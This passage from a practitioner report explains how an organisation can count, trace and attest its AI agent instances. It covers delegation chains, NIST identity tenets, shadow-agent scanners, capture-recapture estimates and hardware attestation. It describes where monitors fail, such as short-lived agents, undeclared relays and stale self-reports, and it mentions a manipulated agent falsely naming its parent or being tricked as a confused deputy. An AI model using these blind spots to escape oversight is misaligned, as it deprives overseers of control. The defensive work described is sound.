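The email system's log shows that instance 9d40 sent the message. The parent of 9d40 was 81c2, whose parent was 7f3a, which Costa started. An investigator can then check whether 7f3a gave a bad instruction or 81c2 passed on a good one incorrectly.

The "original requester" column is useful when a record goes missing. Anyone can usually find the requester by following the parent identifiers, but if the platform deleted 81c2's log along with its environment, the parent identifier on 9d40 would point to a log that no longer exists. The record for 9d40 would still name Costa. The parent identifiers are also needed, because Costa's name alone wouldn't narrow the search much if she had many agents. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, spoke in October of people with "over a hundred agents working for them",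 according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

The platform has to write these fields, because a manipulated sub-agent that could state its own parent could name any instance. A restored snapshot should get a new identifier and a note of the instance it came from, so that the two copies that both tried to refund order 4471 would appear as separate instances. The nightly job has no requester when it runs, so its record should name whoever created the schedule. If an agent created the schedule, the job should inherit that agent's requester and depth, which also prevents a scheduled job from starting again at depth zero.

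Outside services need this information too, and they can't read the retailer's database. OAuth, the standard by which a program gets limited access on someone's behalf, has an extension called token exchange that can put the chain inside the token. Instance 9d40 would present a token that lists Costa as the subject and 9d40 as the current actor, with 81c2 and 7f3a nested behind it. Under the standard, services are to ignore the nested actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the chain helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't limit what 9d40 can do. Limiting it requires each exchange to reduce the rights in the token, so that an instance that only needs to send email can't also read every order. NIST points to ongoing work in a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, on how to do this along chains that include both people and agents.

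Recording one requester per instance may also not be enough, because an agent can act for several people within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If 7f3a combines requests from Costa and Reid, each call should carry the name of the person it is for, since a single label on the instance would be wrong about half the time.

The start of the chain can also be false. If an agent has Costa's password or passkey, it can start another agent in her name, and every later record will trace the work back to her. Forrest proposes requiring proof that an agent can't supply, such as a live face scan. This is his company's product, and it would be excessive for most requests, but it might be reasonable for a change to the registry.

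### NIST's ten tenets

The retailer could build all this from existing parts, but no official standard yet specifies how to combine them for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on one. It published a concept paper in February 2026, invited public comments until 2 April, and received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached.

On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Booth wrote with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they require when taken together:

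- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, captures its actions.

The tenets are meant to work together. One threat NIST considers is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a customer might email the retailer's agent to ask for another customer's address. Delegation would put the sender's identity in the agent's token, and least privilege would limit that token to the sender's own orders. The order system would then refuse the lookup under a fixed rule, even if the email had led the model to attempt it.

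The first requirement's usefulness for counting instances depends largely on what "agent" means. The retailer could claim to meet it with one identity for the support agent or with 1,000 identities for its instances, but an auditor could count the instances only in the second case.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, with example systems it will build in its laboratory from commercial products. Until then, an organisation can use the tenets to review its design, but it can't buy a product certified to satisfy all ten.

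Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticised the earlier paper for leaving out revocation, the step that ends an agent's access when its work is over. This was only partly fair, because the earlier paper included a question about how to revoke agents' keys and listed SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. But it did not list revocation among its main areas of interest. The tenets now include it.

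NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI". Biometric Update reports that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The NCCoE project page accordingly uses "SI agents" for the same kind of agent as before. A search for only one of the two abbreviations will miss some of the guidance documents.

### Enterprise standards, public names and decentralised identifiers

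Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said in October that respondents were divided over whether standards should be "evolutionary or revolutionary", and that more of them favoured evolutionary standards. Several respondents sell identity products, so the balance may reflect what the industry would like to build more than what works best.

In *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Khoury and Cerda support the evolutionary approach of applying existing standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM to agents. This works best within a single organisation. The retailer controls the hosts, so it can observe processes directly and refuse an identity to anything missing from its registry. When it retires an agent, SCIM can remove the agent's accounts from a dozen systems at once. Its engineers may also know these tools already, which helps a lot when they have to account for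 1,000 running instances in an audit.

Aegis Labs (2026), a little-known group, told NIST the opposite. It argued that a system designed for people and service accounts doesn't extend cleanly to agents, which need their own class and a different way of deciding what they may do. This argument has some force for authorisation, because an agent with valid rights can use them in ways nobody foresaw, but less for counting, because an agent instance is a running process like any other. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main existing standards, was more cautious. Replying to a separate NIST request, it said that the identity layer agents rely on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

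Enterprise standards are harder to use when agents from different organisations interact. If a courier company's agent contacts the retailer, the retailer can't inspect the courier's hosts, so it has to trust the courier's platform, staff and key management. A commenter from the company Hushmesh made this point under NIST's August post and added that such dependencies accumulate as more organisations join the chain.

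Agent Name Service, which Ken Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets a company verify an agent from another company it has never dealt with. It works much like the system that turns website names into network addresses. The courier registers its agent under a public name that includes the provider, what the agent can do and its version. A certificate ties the name to a cryptographic key. The retailer looks up the name, gets the agent's address, and checks that whatever responds there holds the right key. The lookup and check could take under a second, and an impostor would fail the check.

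A public name is less useful for verifying a deployment because thousands of instances can answer under one name, just as many servers can answer for one website. The retailer would also have good reasons not to publish its internal agents. Many vendors now offer catalogues of agents called "registries", but some exist mainly to help people and other agents find an agent. An entry in one of these shows that somebody listed the agent, but not that the organisation approved it.

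Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, remove the central issuer. An agent or its operator generates a key and a matching identifier. Anyone can look up the public key and check a signature without asking the agent's employer or an identity provider. Other organisations can then sign statements about that identifier, for example that the courier authorises it to report deliveries. SpruceID wants authorisation policies to work similarly, as signed documents that any system can verify. The case for DIDs is strongest in an open network where no company is in charge and agents may outlast the platform they started on. In a letter to NIST, astral100 (2026) gave the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky, as a working example.

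The freedom to create identifiers also makes them unsuitable for counting agents. With some kinds of DID, one program can generate a million identifiers in a few minutes at almost no cost, and many agents can share a single identifier. The retailer could accept only identifiers for which it has signed a statement, but that would make it a central issuer again.

These designs can be combined. astral100 called NIST's focus on enterprise standards well founded and recommended DIDs as a complement to them. For the retailer's task, it makes sense to start with workload identity inside the company, because only the company can see its own hosts, and to add public names or DIDs when its agents start dealing with outsiders.

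### What an identity leaves unproven

Suppose the retailer does all this, and at 15:00 its identity service lists 1,000 current identities, each matching the registry. The auditor could still doubt the result for two reasons.

First, a valid certificate doesn't prove that the software is unaltered. SPIRE can check the software image before it issues an identity, but an agent's instructions and tools may come from somewhere else after the process starts. If a developer puts the refund tool back in a live session, the certificate stays the same. A commenter on NIST's August post wrote, "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same." Showing that an instance is running the approved configuration requires separate evidence.

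The list also includes only instances that requested an identity. If 20 developers are running old clones of the support agent on their laptops, under their own accounts, the true number is 1,020 but the list still shows 1,000. The retailer can reduce this gap by making its order and payment systems refuse any caller without a workload identity. A clone's attempt to look up an order would then fail and appear in a log. But a clone that works from a downloaded file of orders and sends email from a developer's personal account never contacts those systems, so they can't refuse it or log its activity.

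## Finding the instances that are running

The retailer's identity service can list the 1,000 instances that requested an identity, but not the clones that never did. The retailer's other sources are also incomplete: an orchestrator lists only what it started, a network log shows only what crossed the network, and a bill shows only what somebody paid for. An inventory therefore has to combine several sources, and anyone who relies on it needs to know which kinds of instance none of them would detect.

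| Source | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator listings | Every instance the orchestrator started, with its host, start time and software image | Anything started elsewhere, and sub-agents that share a process |
| Scans of employees' machines | Agent programs, their settings, and processes connected to a known model service | Computers the company doesn't manage, agents that ran between two scans, agents in the cloud |
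| Identity-provider records | Agents with their own identity, and often when they last used it | Agents on a person's account, and how many instances share one identity |
| Traffic to model providers | Machines on the company network that contact a known model service | Models that run on the laptop itself, laptops on other networks, and which program made the connection |
| Hosted agent platforms | Agents built on that platform, and sometimes their sessions | Agents on every other platform |
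| Code repositories | Definitions, including old clones | Whether anything is running, and agents that nobody built from the repository |
| Bills | Accounts that pay for model use, including ones the IT department didn't open | Free services, local models, and how many instances share an account |

For the support agent, the orchestrators' lists are the best place to start, because the orchestrators launched almost all of its instances. The lists don't cover the old clones on developers' laptops.

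### Searching staff computers

A log of outgoing connections often fails to reveal a clone running on a laptop, even though the clone has to reach a model, usually over the internet. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why. The connection is encrypted, and its address may belong to a content-delivery network that serves many unrelated websites. The agent may also go through a reseller of many companies' models, or through a relay with an innocent-looking name. The log doesn't show which program opened the connection. If the developer works from home without going through the company's network, or runs the model on the laptop, no connection to the model appears in the log.

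Software on the laptop can detect more. A list of installed products would include a commercial coding agent such as Cursor, but it may miss a home-made agent, which can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. The software can also look for agent-like behaviour, such as a program that stays connected to a remote service and runs commands, but ordinary developer tools do this too. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI, and that the pattern of processes and connections alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

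The tool Agent Detector combines several clues to find agents on Windows computers. Once an hour, it checks which processes are connected to a known model service, using the computer's record of recent address lookups to identify the connections. It then checks whether any of those processes has also started a command shell, which suggests that the process is acting on the model's output. It also uses information from configuration files, installed software and Windows' record of programs that have run.

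The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins, and in most runs it found every agent. The researchers built both the tool and the test, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors. The tool's failures may be more useful to the retailer than its successes, because other scanners probably share some of them. It missed very short-lived agents, agents behind undeclared relays and agents inside Windows' built-in Linux environment. For services behind a shared content-delivery network, the lookup record kept the name for only one to five minutes.

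About one scan in three found an agent that ran intermittently. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would have a 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, chance of finding such an agent at least once. But scans on the hour would always miss an agent that starts at ten past each hour and runs for five minutes. Scanning at random times avoids this. A detection at 10:00 also doesn't show that the agent is still running at 15:00, so each inventory entry needs to record when a source last detected the instance.

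Many agents list their tool servers in a configuration file in the user's profile, and the file stays there when the agent is closed. The file is good evidence that somebody set up an agent on the user's laptop, but an inventory of running instances should mark the agent as "installed" until someone finds its process running.

Commercial security products can monitor a computer continuously. One of them, CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, looks for known and unknown agents on supported Windows, macOS and Linux machines (CrowdStrike, 2026). Continuous monitoring should catch more short-lived agents than an hourly scan, but it only covers computers on which the company has installed the software, which leaves out a developer's personal computer.

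### What platforms, identity providers and bills add

Lists from hosted platforms are easy to get, but they often count agents rather than running instances. Microsoft Defender, a security product, has an inventory, still in preview, of agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, AWS Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. It shows each agent's attributes and security status. If the retailer had built its support agent on one of these platforms, the inventory would probably show one agent however many copies were running. To count instances, the retailer would also need the platform's list of sessions.

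Identity providers increasingly search for agents instead of waiting for someone to register them. Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents* describes finding each kind of agent through a different connected product. A browser plugin finds unapproved AI in the browser, Salesforce and Copilot Studio report the agents built on them, and CrowdStrike's software reports agents running on local machines. If the retailer connects only Salesforce, Okta will list no local agents even if some are running.

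Bills can reveal agents that every technical source misses. A developer's £20 monthly expense claim for a model subscription may be the only sign of a clone on a home computer. But bills arrive late and are a poor guide to how many instances are running, since one busy instance can cost as much as a hundred quiet ones. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 2,000 technology executives, found that 85% lacked full real-time visibility of their AI spending.

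### When the sources disagree

When every list is incomplete, even the longest can miss instances, and an instance that only one source reports may still be running. Oswal and Cadeddu compare code that constructs an agent, deployments that run one and credentials issued to one, and look for ungoverned agents where these sources disagree.

Here is how that could work at the retailer. Oswal and Cadeddu discuss the first two patterns, and the other three extend their reasoning.

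| In the code? | Running? | Own credential? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Somebody built the agent and never deployed it, so there is nothing to stop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Somebody gave a credential to an agent that the company's code doesn't account for |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent is using a person's account or a shared key |
| No | Yes | No | A private clone or script, probably on a laptop |
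| No | No | Yes | A leftover credential that a later instance could use |

The retailer would miss all of this if it checked only the totals. Even if it counted 40 agents in its code, 40 in its deployments and 40 in its credentials, the three lists could still contain different agents.

The idea is plausible, but Oswal and Cadeddu report no results from trying it, so their paper doesn't show how many ungoverned agents the method finds or how many disagreements turn out to be clerical errors. In August 2026, their scanner for finding agents was a tested library, but their running system didn't call it.

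A disagreement can also mean that one source has stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a record-verifying component of their own system that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A laptop scanner could fail in the same way, and its "no agents found" result would look like evidence that no agents were running. The retailer can guard against this by starting a harmless test agent on a different laptop each day and checking that the scanner finds it.

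### Matching records to one instance

Before the retailer can compare its sources, it has to work out which records describe the same instance. For example, instance 7f3a started in Europe at 11:42. The orchestrator lists it as "support-eu-41" on host 17, with the network address 10.4.2.19. The identity service lists a certificate for *support-agent/europe/7f3a*, which it issued on host 17 two seconds after the instance started. The network log doesn't name the instance and shows only a connection from 10.4.2.19 to the model provider at 11:43. Adding up the three lists would count the instance three times.

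The orchestrator and the network log both record the address, so the retailer can match their records by address and time. It needs the time because orchestrators reuse addresses. If 7f3a ends at 12:10 and a new instance gets 10.4.2.19 a minute later, matching by address alone would attribute the new instance's traffic to 7f3a. If the new instance is running version 7, the retailer would miss an instance it was looking for.

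The orchestrator's and identity service's records show the same host and nearly the same start time. That's enough to match them on a quiet host, but not on one that starts ten instances in the same second. Giving each instance a unique identifier that is never reused, and writing it into every record, is more reliable. Kubernetes already assigns one to each "pod", the unit in which it runs programs, and the retailer could include it in the workload identity. On a laptop, the combination of machine, process number and start time usually identifies an instance uniquely. The process number alone doesn't, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

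Even a single source can count an instance several times. Canale and Soulis point out that a working agent is often a tree of processes: the main program, the tool servers it has started, and the shells and browsers they use. A simple scan would list a coding agent with three tool servers and two open shells as six processes. Counting each tree as one instance fixes this but misses any sub-agents within the tree. A better rule is to count the processes that let a model choose actions and ignore those that only carry them out. This would still miss sub-agents that share their parent's process, so the retailer needs the agent software's own log to find them.

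Old records cause double counting too. Microsoft's security portal has a table that stores several snapshots of each agent, and Microsoft tells users to select the latest snapshot for each one. If the table held 12 snapshots of each of 40 agents, counting the rows would give 480.

Matching records too loosely is more dangerous, because it hides instances. The original and the restored copy that both tried to refund order 4471 had the same session identifier and token, so a program that matched records on either would report one instance. The hosts' records would show that instance on two machines at once, so the retailer should keep records separate when they overlap in time on different machines, whatever else they share.

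Some matches will stay doubtful, and the inventory should list them as doubtful. For example, the retailer might have 940 confirmed instances, plus 60 records from the orchestrators and 60 from the network log that might or might not belong together. If they all match, it has 1,000 instances, which is exactly its limit. If none do, it has 1,060. The total should be reported as "1,000 to 1,060" so that the retailer can see that the doubtful matches determine whether it is over its limit. Instances that start or end during the count widen the range further.

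### Comparing the inventory with the registry

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance covers reconciliation in half a sentence, "periodically reconcile the registry against the live set of agents". It then sets out a rule on denying access to anything missing from the registry.

The retailer reconciles its inventory with the registry by comparing them in both directions. Suppose the inventory lists 450 support instances on servers in Europe, 350 in North America and 212 in Asia, plus 20 clones on laptops. Starting from the inventory, the retailer looks for a registry entry for each instance and finds none for the 20 clones. A check for registration alone would pass all 1,012 server instances because they belong to a registered agent, but that agent's entry allows only 200 instances in Asia, so 12 are surplus.

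The retailer goes through the registry and looks for instances of each agent it has approved. If it has approved 50 copies of a returns agent and finds none, the agent may have been idle, somebody may have retired it without updating the registry, or the source that should have found it may be broken. The retailer would not notice the missing copies if it checked only the inventory.

The guidance doesn't specify how often "periodically" means, or how an organisation should establish "the live set". Establishing the live set is harder if some agents avoid every system that keeps a list. The guidance also recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, so the organisation at least isn't relying on the agents' own accounts.

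Denying access to unregistered instances works between reconciliations. If an unregistered instance tries to look up an order at 15:20, the order system can refuse it at once, even if the next reconciliation isn't until midnight. But this fails while instances share credentials, because a clone that had copied the European key would present a registered key. Only reconciliation against some other source, such as a laptop scan, would find a clone that never contacts a company system.

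If the retailer switched on the rule while half its legitimate agents were missing from the registry, those agents would stop working. To avoid this, it could first log what the rule would refuse, then register or remove the agents that appear in the log.

Refusals are also a useful source for the inventory. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any type of action that nobody has defined, and records the attempt so that staff can see what agents are trying to do. It keeps one row for each organisation and type of action instead of one for each attempt, because a refused agent may retry in a loop and fill the table. Because one agent can be refused thousands of times, the number of refusals is a poor guide to the number of instances.

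Automatic registration can make the comparison meaningless. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which CrowdStrike's software found an engineer's coding agent and registered it with an identity provider without anyone enrolling it. This saves work and gives the agent an identity that staff can monitor. But if the retailer treated such entries as approval, every agent the software found would count as authorised, and the comparison would never show a discrepancy. An automatic entry should have a status such as "found, not approved" until a person has decided whether to approve the agent.

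### Estimating what every source missed

Two incomplete sources can give a rough idea of how many instances both missed. Suppose the retailer wants to know how many agent instances were running on staff computers at 11:00 on Tuesday. Source A, a scan of the computers, finds 400. Source B, the log of connections to model providers, identifies 300. Matching shows that 240 are in both, so the two sources together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different instances.

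Ecologists solve the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has a mark. The method is called capture-recapture. Here, source A's 400 instances are the marked fish. Source B found 240 of them, or 60%. If B is just as likely to find the instances that A missed, its 300 are also 60% of the total, so the total is 500:

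total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The sources recorded 460 instances, so about 40 are unrecorded. Allowing only for chance, the usual 95% range for the total is roughly 480 to 520, which means between 20 and 60 unrecorded instances.

The larger problem is the assumption about B. Suppose another 200 agents were running on personal computers that the scan doesn't cover and that don't use the company's network. The true total would be 700, but A, B and the overlap would stay the same, so the formula would still give 500. The method can only estimate instances that the sources had some chance of finding.

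The estimate is also too low when both sources are more likely to miss the same kind of instance. The scan and the connection log both detect agents that run all day more reliably than agents that run for a few minutes. In the following example, 1,000 instances ran at some point on Tuesday, and each source detected 80% of the long-running ones and 20% of the short-lived ones.

| | Actually ran | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
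|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran all day | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 | 500 |
| Ran for a few minutes | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Both kinds together | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 340 | 735 |

The combined figures give an estimate of about 75 unseen instances, but the real number is 340. Most of the overlap comes from instances that are easy to find, so the sources look more thorough than they are. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answer here, because within each kind every instance is equally easy to find. The retailer could split its own data by how long each instance ran, or by operating system or department. Splitting the data won't help with a kind of agent that neither source ever finds.

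Two sources may also be less independent than they look. If the retailer used CrowdStrike's list as source A and Okta's list of local agents as source B, B would be a copy of A. Both would contain the same 400 agents, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missing.

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the retailer failed to recognise 40 of the 240 shared instances, the overlap would fall to 200 and the estimate would rise to 600. If it wrongly merged 40 pairs of different instances, the overlap would rise to 280 and the estimate would fall to about 429. The estimate would also be far too high if the two sources mostly covered different places, such as servers and laptops, because the small overlap would look like a sign of many undetected instances.

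The test agents let the retailer check a source without a second one. If the retailer starts 50 of them on staff computers and the scan finds 30, the scan's detection rate is about 60%. If the scan also finds 300 real agents, the estimated total is about 500. The test agents have to be as hard to find as the real ones, so some should be short scripts that run briefly and at odd times. Almost any scanner would detect a well-known coding agent left open all day, so a test using only such agents could overestimate the detection rate.

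### What the published counts measure

In September 2026, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened the keynote introducing Falcon Guardian by describing an unnamed Fortune 500 customer that had turned on agent discovery in August. The customer found 18,000 agents active on its computers, but had approved only 300. This was a sales presentation, and CrowdStrike had an obvious interest in a large gap. The company wouldn't tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without permission.

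It isn't clear what counted as one agent either. The 18,000 included products such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which suggests that many were coding tools on individual developers' machines. Falcon Guardian lets a company decide which types of agent may run. If the 300 were approved types or users and the 18,000 were copies on laptops, an average of 60 copies per approval would explain the whole gap, even if every product was allowed. The customer may well have had thousands of unapproved agents, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

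The count depends heavily on whether it covers applications or instances. CrowdStrike has detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million "application instances", almost 90,000 times as many.

The 82% in the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey is the share of organisations reported to have discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, whether they found one or 5,000. The figure comes from 418 IT and security professionals who answered online in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. In the announcement's headline, these organisations "have" unknown agents, which is a different claim, because an agent is no longer unknown once somebody discovers it.

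In the same survey, 68% were confident they could see their agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance treats the 82% as contradicting that confidence. Some of those respondents are probably overconfident. But a company with good scanners will discover more unknown agents than one that never looks, and it will have better reason to feel confident. The survey's location data are more useful for planning a search. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), so the retailer might start with its scripts.

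IBM reports a bleaker figure, that only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. It credits its own research arm, the Institute for Business Value, but gives no sample, date or question wording. IBM also sells software for managing agents. Organisations would find it hard to judge whether their own inventories are complete, because they don't know about the agents that are missing, and some of the 18% may have stopped looking too early.

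Estimates of how many agents companies have vary widely. Technology executives surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value expected their organisations to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than in early 2026, which implies that they had about 1,200 then. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey with the identity company Strata, 58% of organisations said they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the Alliance noted confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. CrowdStrike, citing outside research that it didn't identify, has told investors that there are about 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, the average organisation in IBM's survey, with about 33,500 employees, would have about three million agents instead of 1,200.

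Differences between companies can't explain a gap of that size, so the figures must be counts of different things. Before using such a figure, the retailer could ask the supplier how it would count a developer who has Cursor open in two windows, three sub-agents working in one of them, and Codex installed but closed.

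## Checking that an instance runs the approved configuration

Even if reconciliation matches instance 7f3a to the support agent's registry entry, 7f3a may no longer have version 8's instructions and tools. To check, the retailer needs an exact description of what it approved, a measurement of what is running, and a way to compare them.

### From a list of parts to a digest

A *manifest* is a file that lists every part of a configuration. The manifest for version 8 might look like this (all details are invented).

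| Part | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's name for the model, with its release date, and settings such as the maximum length of a reply |
| Instructions | A digest of the full system prompt |
| Tools | Order lookup 2.3 and email 1.7, each with a digest of its description, input format and code |
| Permissions | Read orders from the last two years; send email |
| Outside information | The help pages and the customer's own conversation history |
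| Sub-agents | Up to three per instance, all on version 8 |
| Software image | The image's digest |

The sub-agent row gives version 8 by number because a file can't contain its own digest. From here, the retailer goes through five steps.

1. It writes the manifest in a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and one convention for spaces, numbers and line endings. Otherwise two teams could describe the same configuration and get different digests because one of them listed email before order lookup.
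2. It runs the file through a digest function such as SHA-256, which returns 64 characters however long the file is. Here they begin 9f3c.
3. Costa signs the digest and version number with a key that the developers can't use. If someone later replaces the digest in the registry, the new one won't have a valid signature.
4. A measuring program builds a second manifest from what it finds in the running instance, in the same fixed form, and computes its digest.
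5. The retailer compares the two digests. If they match, every part that the program measured is the same as the approved one.

Even a one-word edit produces a completely different digest. The SHA-256 digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but changing "dog" to "cog" makes it begin with e4c4d8f3. Changing "never promise a refund" to "rarely promise a refund" in version 8's instructions might change the digest from 9f3c to 2b71. Correcting a spelling mistake would change it just as much, so you can't tell from a mismatch what changed or whether it matters.

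Keeping a digest for each part as well as for the whole solves most of this. If only the tools digest differs, Costa knows to check the tools. Separate digests also save work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that measures an agent's software, model and inputs in layers and calculates only what is new. If 50 support instances shared a host, Omega would measure their common software once and then only what each instance adds.

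### Who takes the measurement

Suppose a developer puts the refund tool back in instance 7f3a at 14:00. Whether the retailer notices depends on who builds the second manifest.

| Who measures | What it examines | Would it catch the refund tool? |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Its own settings | Only if its code is unaltered and computes a new digest each time |
| The host | The process, its files and its software image | If the tool list is somewhere the host looks, and it looks again after 14:00 |
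| A gateway in front of the model | The model name, instructions and tool list in each request | Yes, at the next request |
| Protected hardware | The software that the machine loaded at launch | Not unless the launched software also measures later changes |

A self-report can be wrong without anyone lying. If the program computes its digest at start-up and repeats it whenever someone asks, 7f3a will still report 9f3c at 15:00. Signing the report doesn't help. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the signature proves that a key held by the software produced the record, but not what that software was.

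The gateway works well in this example because the model can only choose from the tools listed for it, and each request usually includes that list. The gateway would also detect instructions that an operator had added during the session. However, it can't check what a tool's code does or what the order system lets the instance read. An instance that reaches the model by another route bypasses the gateway, so the retailer should give the model provider's key only to the gateway. A vendor's hosted agent platform may not have a place for a gateway, in which case the retailer depends on the platform's own report.

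Protected hardware is best at detecting a tampered host, which could falsify any report from its own software. The hardware signs its report with a key that the operator can't extract, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence still depends on the quality of the hardware's implementation, an up-to-date reference manifest, and trust in the manufacturer's attestation service.

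For the support agent, it makes sense to combine methods, with the gateway checking instructions and tools and the hardware checking the host and software image. The inventory should record the source and time of each result, because "9f3c, reported by the instance at start-up" is much weaker evidence than "9f3c, measured by the gateway at 15:00".

### Remote attestation in order

Remote attestation lets someone check a machine from another location. The usual design comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Sokolov explains how it could apply to agents. At the retailer, it might work as follows.

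1. The retailer records the measurements it expects from an approved machine, called reference values. The chip's manufacturer supplies statements, called endorsements, about the chip and its keys.
2. As the machine starts, it measures each component before loading it. The chip combines each measurement with the result so far: new value = digest(old value + digest of the next component). The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order.
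3. The payment service wants to know whether to trust instance 7f3a's machine. A separate checking service, the verifier, sends the machine a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once.
4. The chip signs its measurements together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The verifier sends its result to the payment service, which decides whether to accept requests from the machine.

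The nonce stops an attacker from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the machine. Because the verifier is separate from the machine, the software being checked doesn't verify itself.

Sokolov tested this on one workstation with a software-emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common security chip. The verifier accepted a report that showed a good state and included a fresh nonce. When he changed the measurement that stood for the model, the verifier rejected the report because the values no longer matched, although the signature was still valid. It also rejected an old report sent in answer to a new nonce. Finally, he tied the record of an agent's action to the signed report, and a forged record failed the check.

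Sokolov describes this test as a demonstration of the steps. It used an imitation chip, which can't provide a hardware guarantee. The "model" was a placeholder digest, so the test didn't measure a real model file. His verifier was a minimal stand-in that didn't check the manufacturer's endorsements.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, inside an enclave on a real cloud service, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is an isolated part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't easily inspect or alter. The platform signed a report for each response. Users could detect all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed report, and all 100 attempts to alter the response.

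Generating a response in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing the signed report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Cost was a bigger problem, because the enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. If each of the retailer's 1,000 instances needed its own enclave machine, the bill would rise from about $10 to $192 an hour.

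Jin and colleagues left the agent out of the measurement so that its developer could keep it private. The enclave measures the guardrail first and loads the agent afterwards, so a developer could rewrite the agent's instructions without affecting the proof. The retailer could include its own agent in the measured program, but then every edit to the instructions would require a new reference value. When a supplier offers an attestation, the retailer should first ask which parts of the system it covers.

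### Three designs and what their tests covered

Several research groups have designed ways to attach a verifiable configuration to an agent. Their tests covered very different things, and none shows that a whole deployment is running the approved configuration.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype registry for sharing agents. When a developer publishes an agent, the registry checks its manifest, converts it to a standard form and stores it under its digest. Anyone who downloads the manifest can recompute the digest and compare it with the stored one. An edited manifest has a different digest and becomes a new entry, so nobody can alter a published version and keep its version number. A separate append-only log records when an agent is deprecated, retired or revoked.

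The team tested only how well people could find agents in AgentHub. With 8 agents and 24 queries, the best search method put the right agent first 83% of the time. The team had planned security tests but not yet run them, so they hadn't shown whether the manifests would expose a tampered agent. AgentHub also doesn't run agents. Recomputing the digest shows that the manifest is intact, but the retailer would need one of the measurements above to show that 7f3a is running what the manifest describes.

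*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host might be malicious. The paper's Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools, and how to verify that the agent used each one. The agent's identifier is a digest of the whole document, so changing a tool changes the identifier. In the published sample, the model entry contains a dated model name, the provider's address, and digests of the code that builds each request and reads each reply.

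To verify a call to a rented model, VET uses a third party called a notary. The notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's host and the model provider, but can't read the messages. It then signs a commitment to the exchange, and the host can use this signed commitment to prove that a particular reply came from the provider's server. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

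Grigor and colleagues tested this for speed. A first message to OpenAI's GPT-4o took 3.3 seconds with the notary and 2.2 without. By the 32nd message in a conversation, the time with the notary had risen to 7.3 seconds, because the notary has to handle a longer exchange each time. They consider this acceptable for occasional, valuable decisions such as trades, but customers in a long support chat would notice the delay. Sending the calls through protected hardware instead added at most about 20%, but that hardware handles the messages in readable form.

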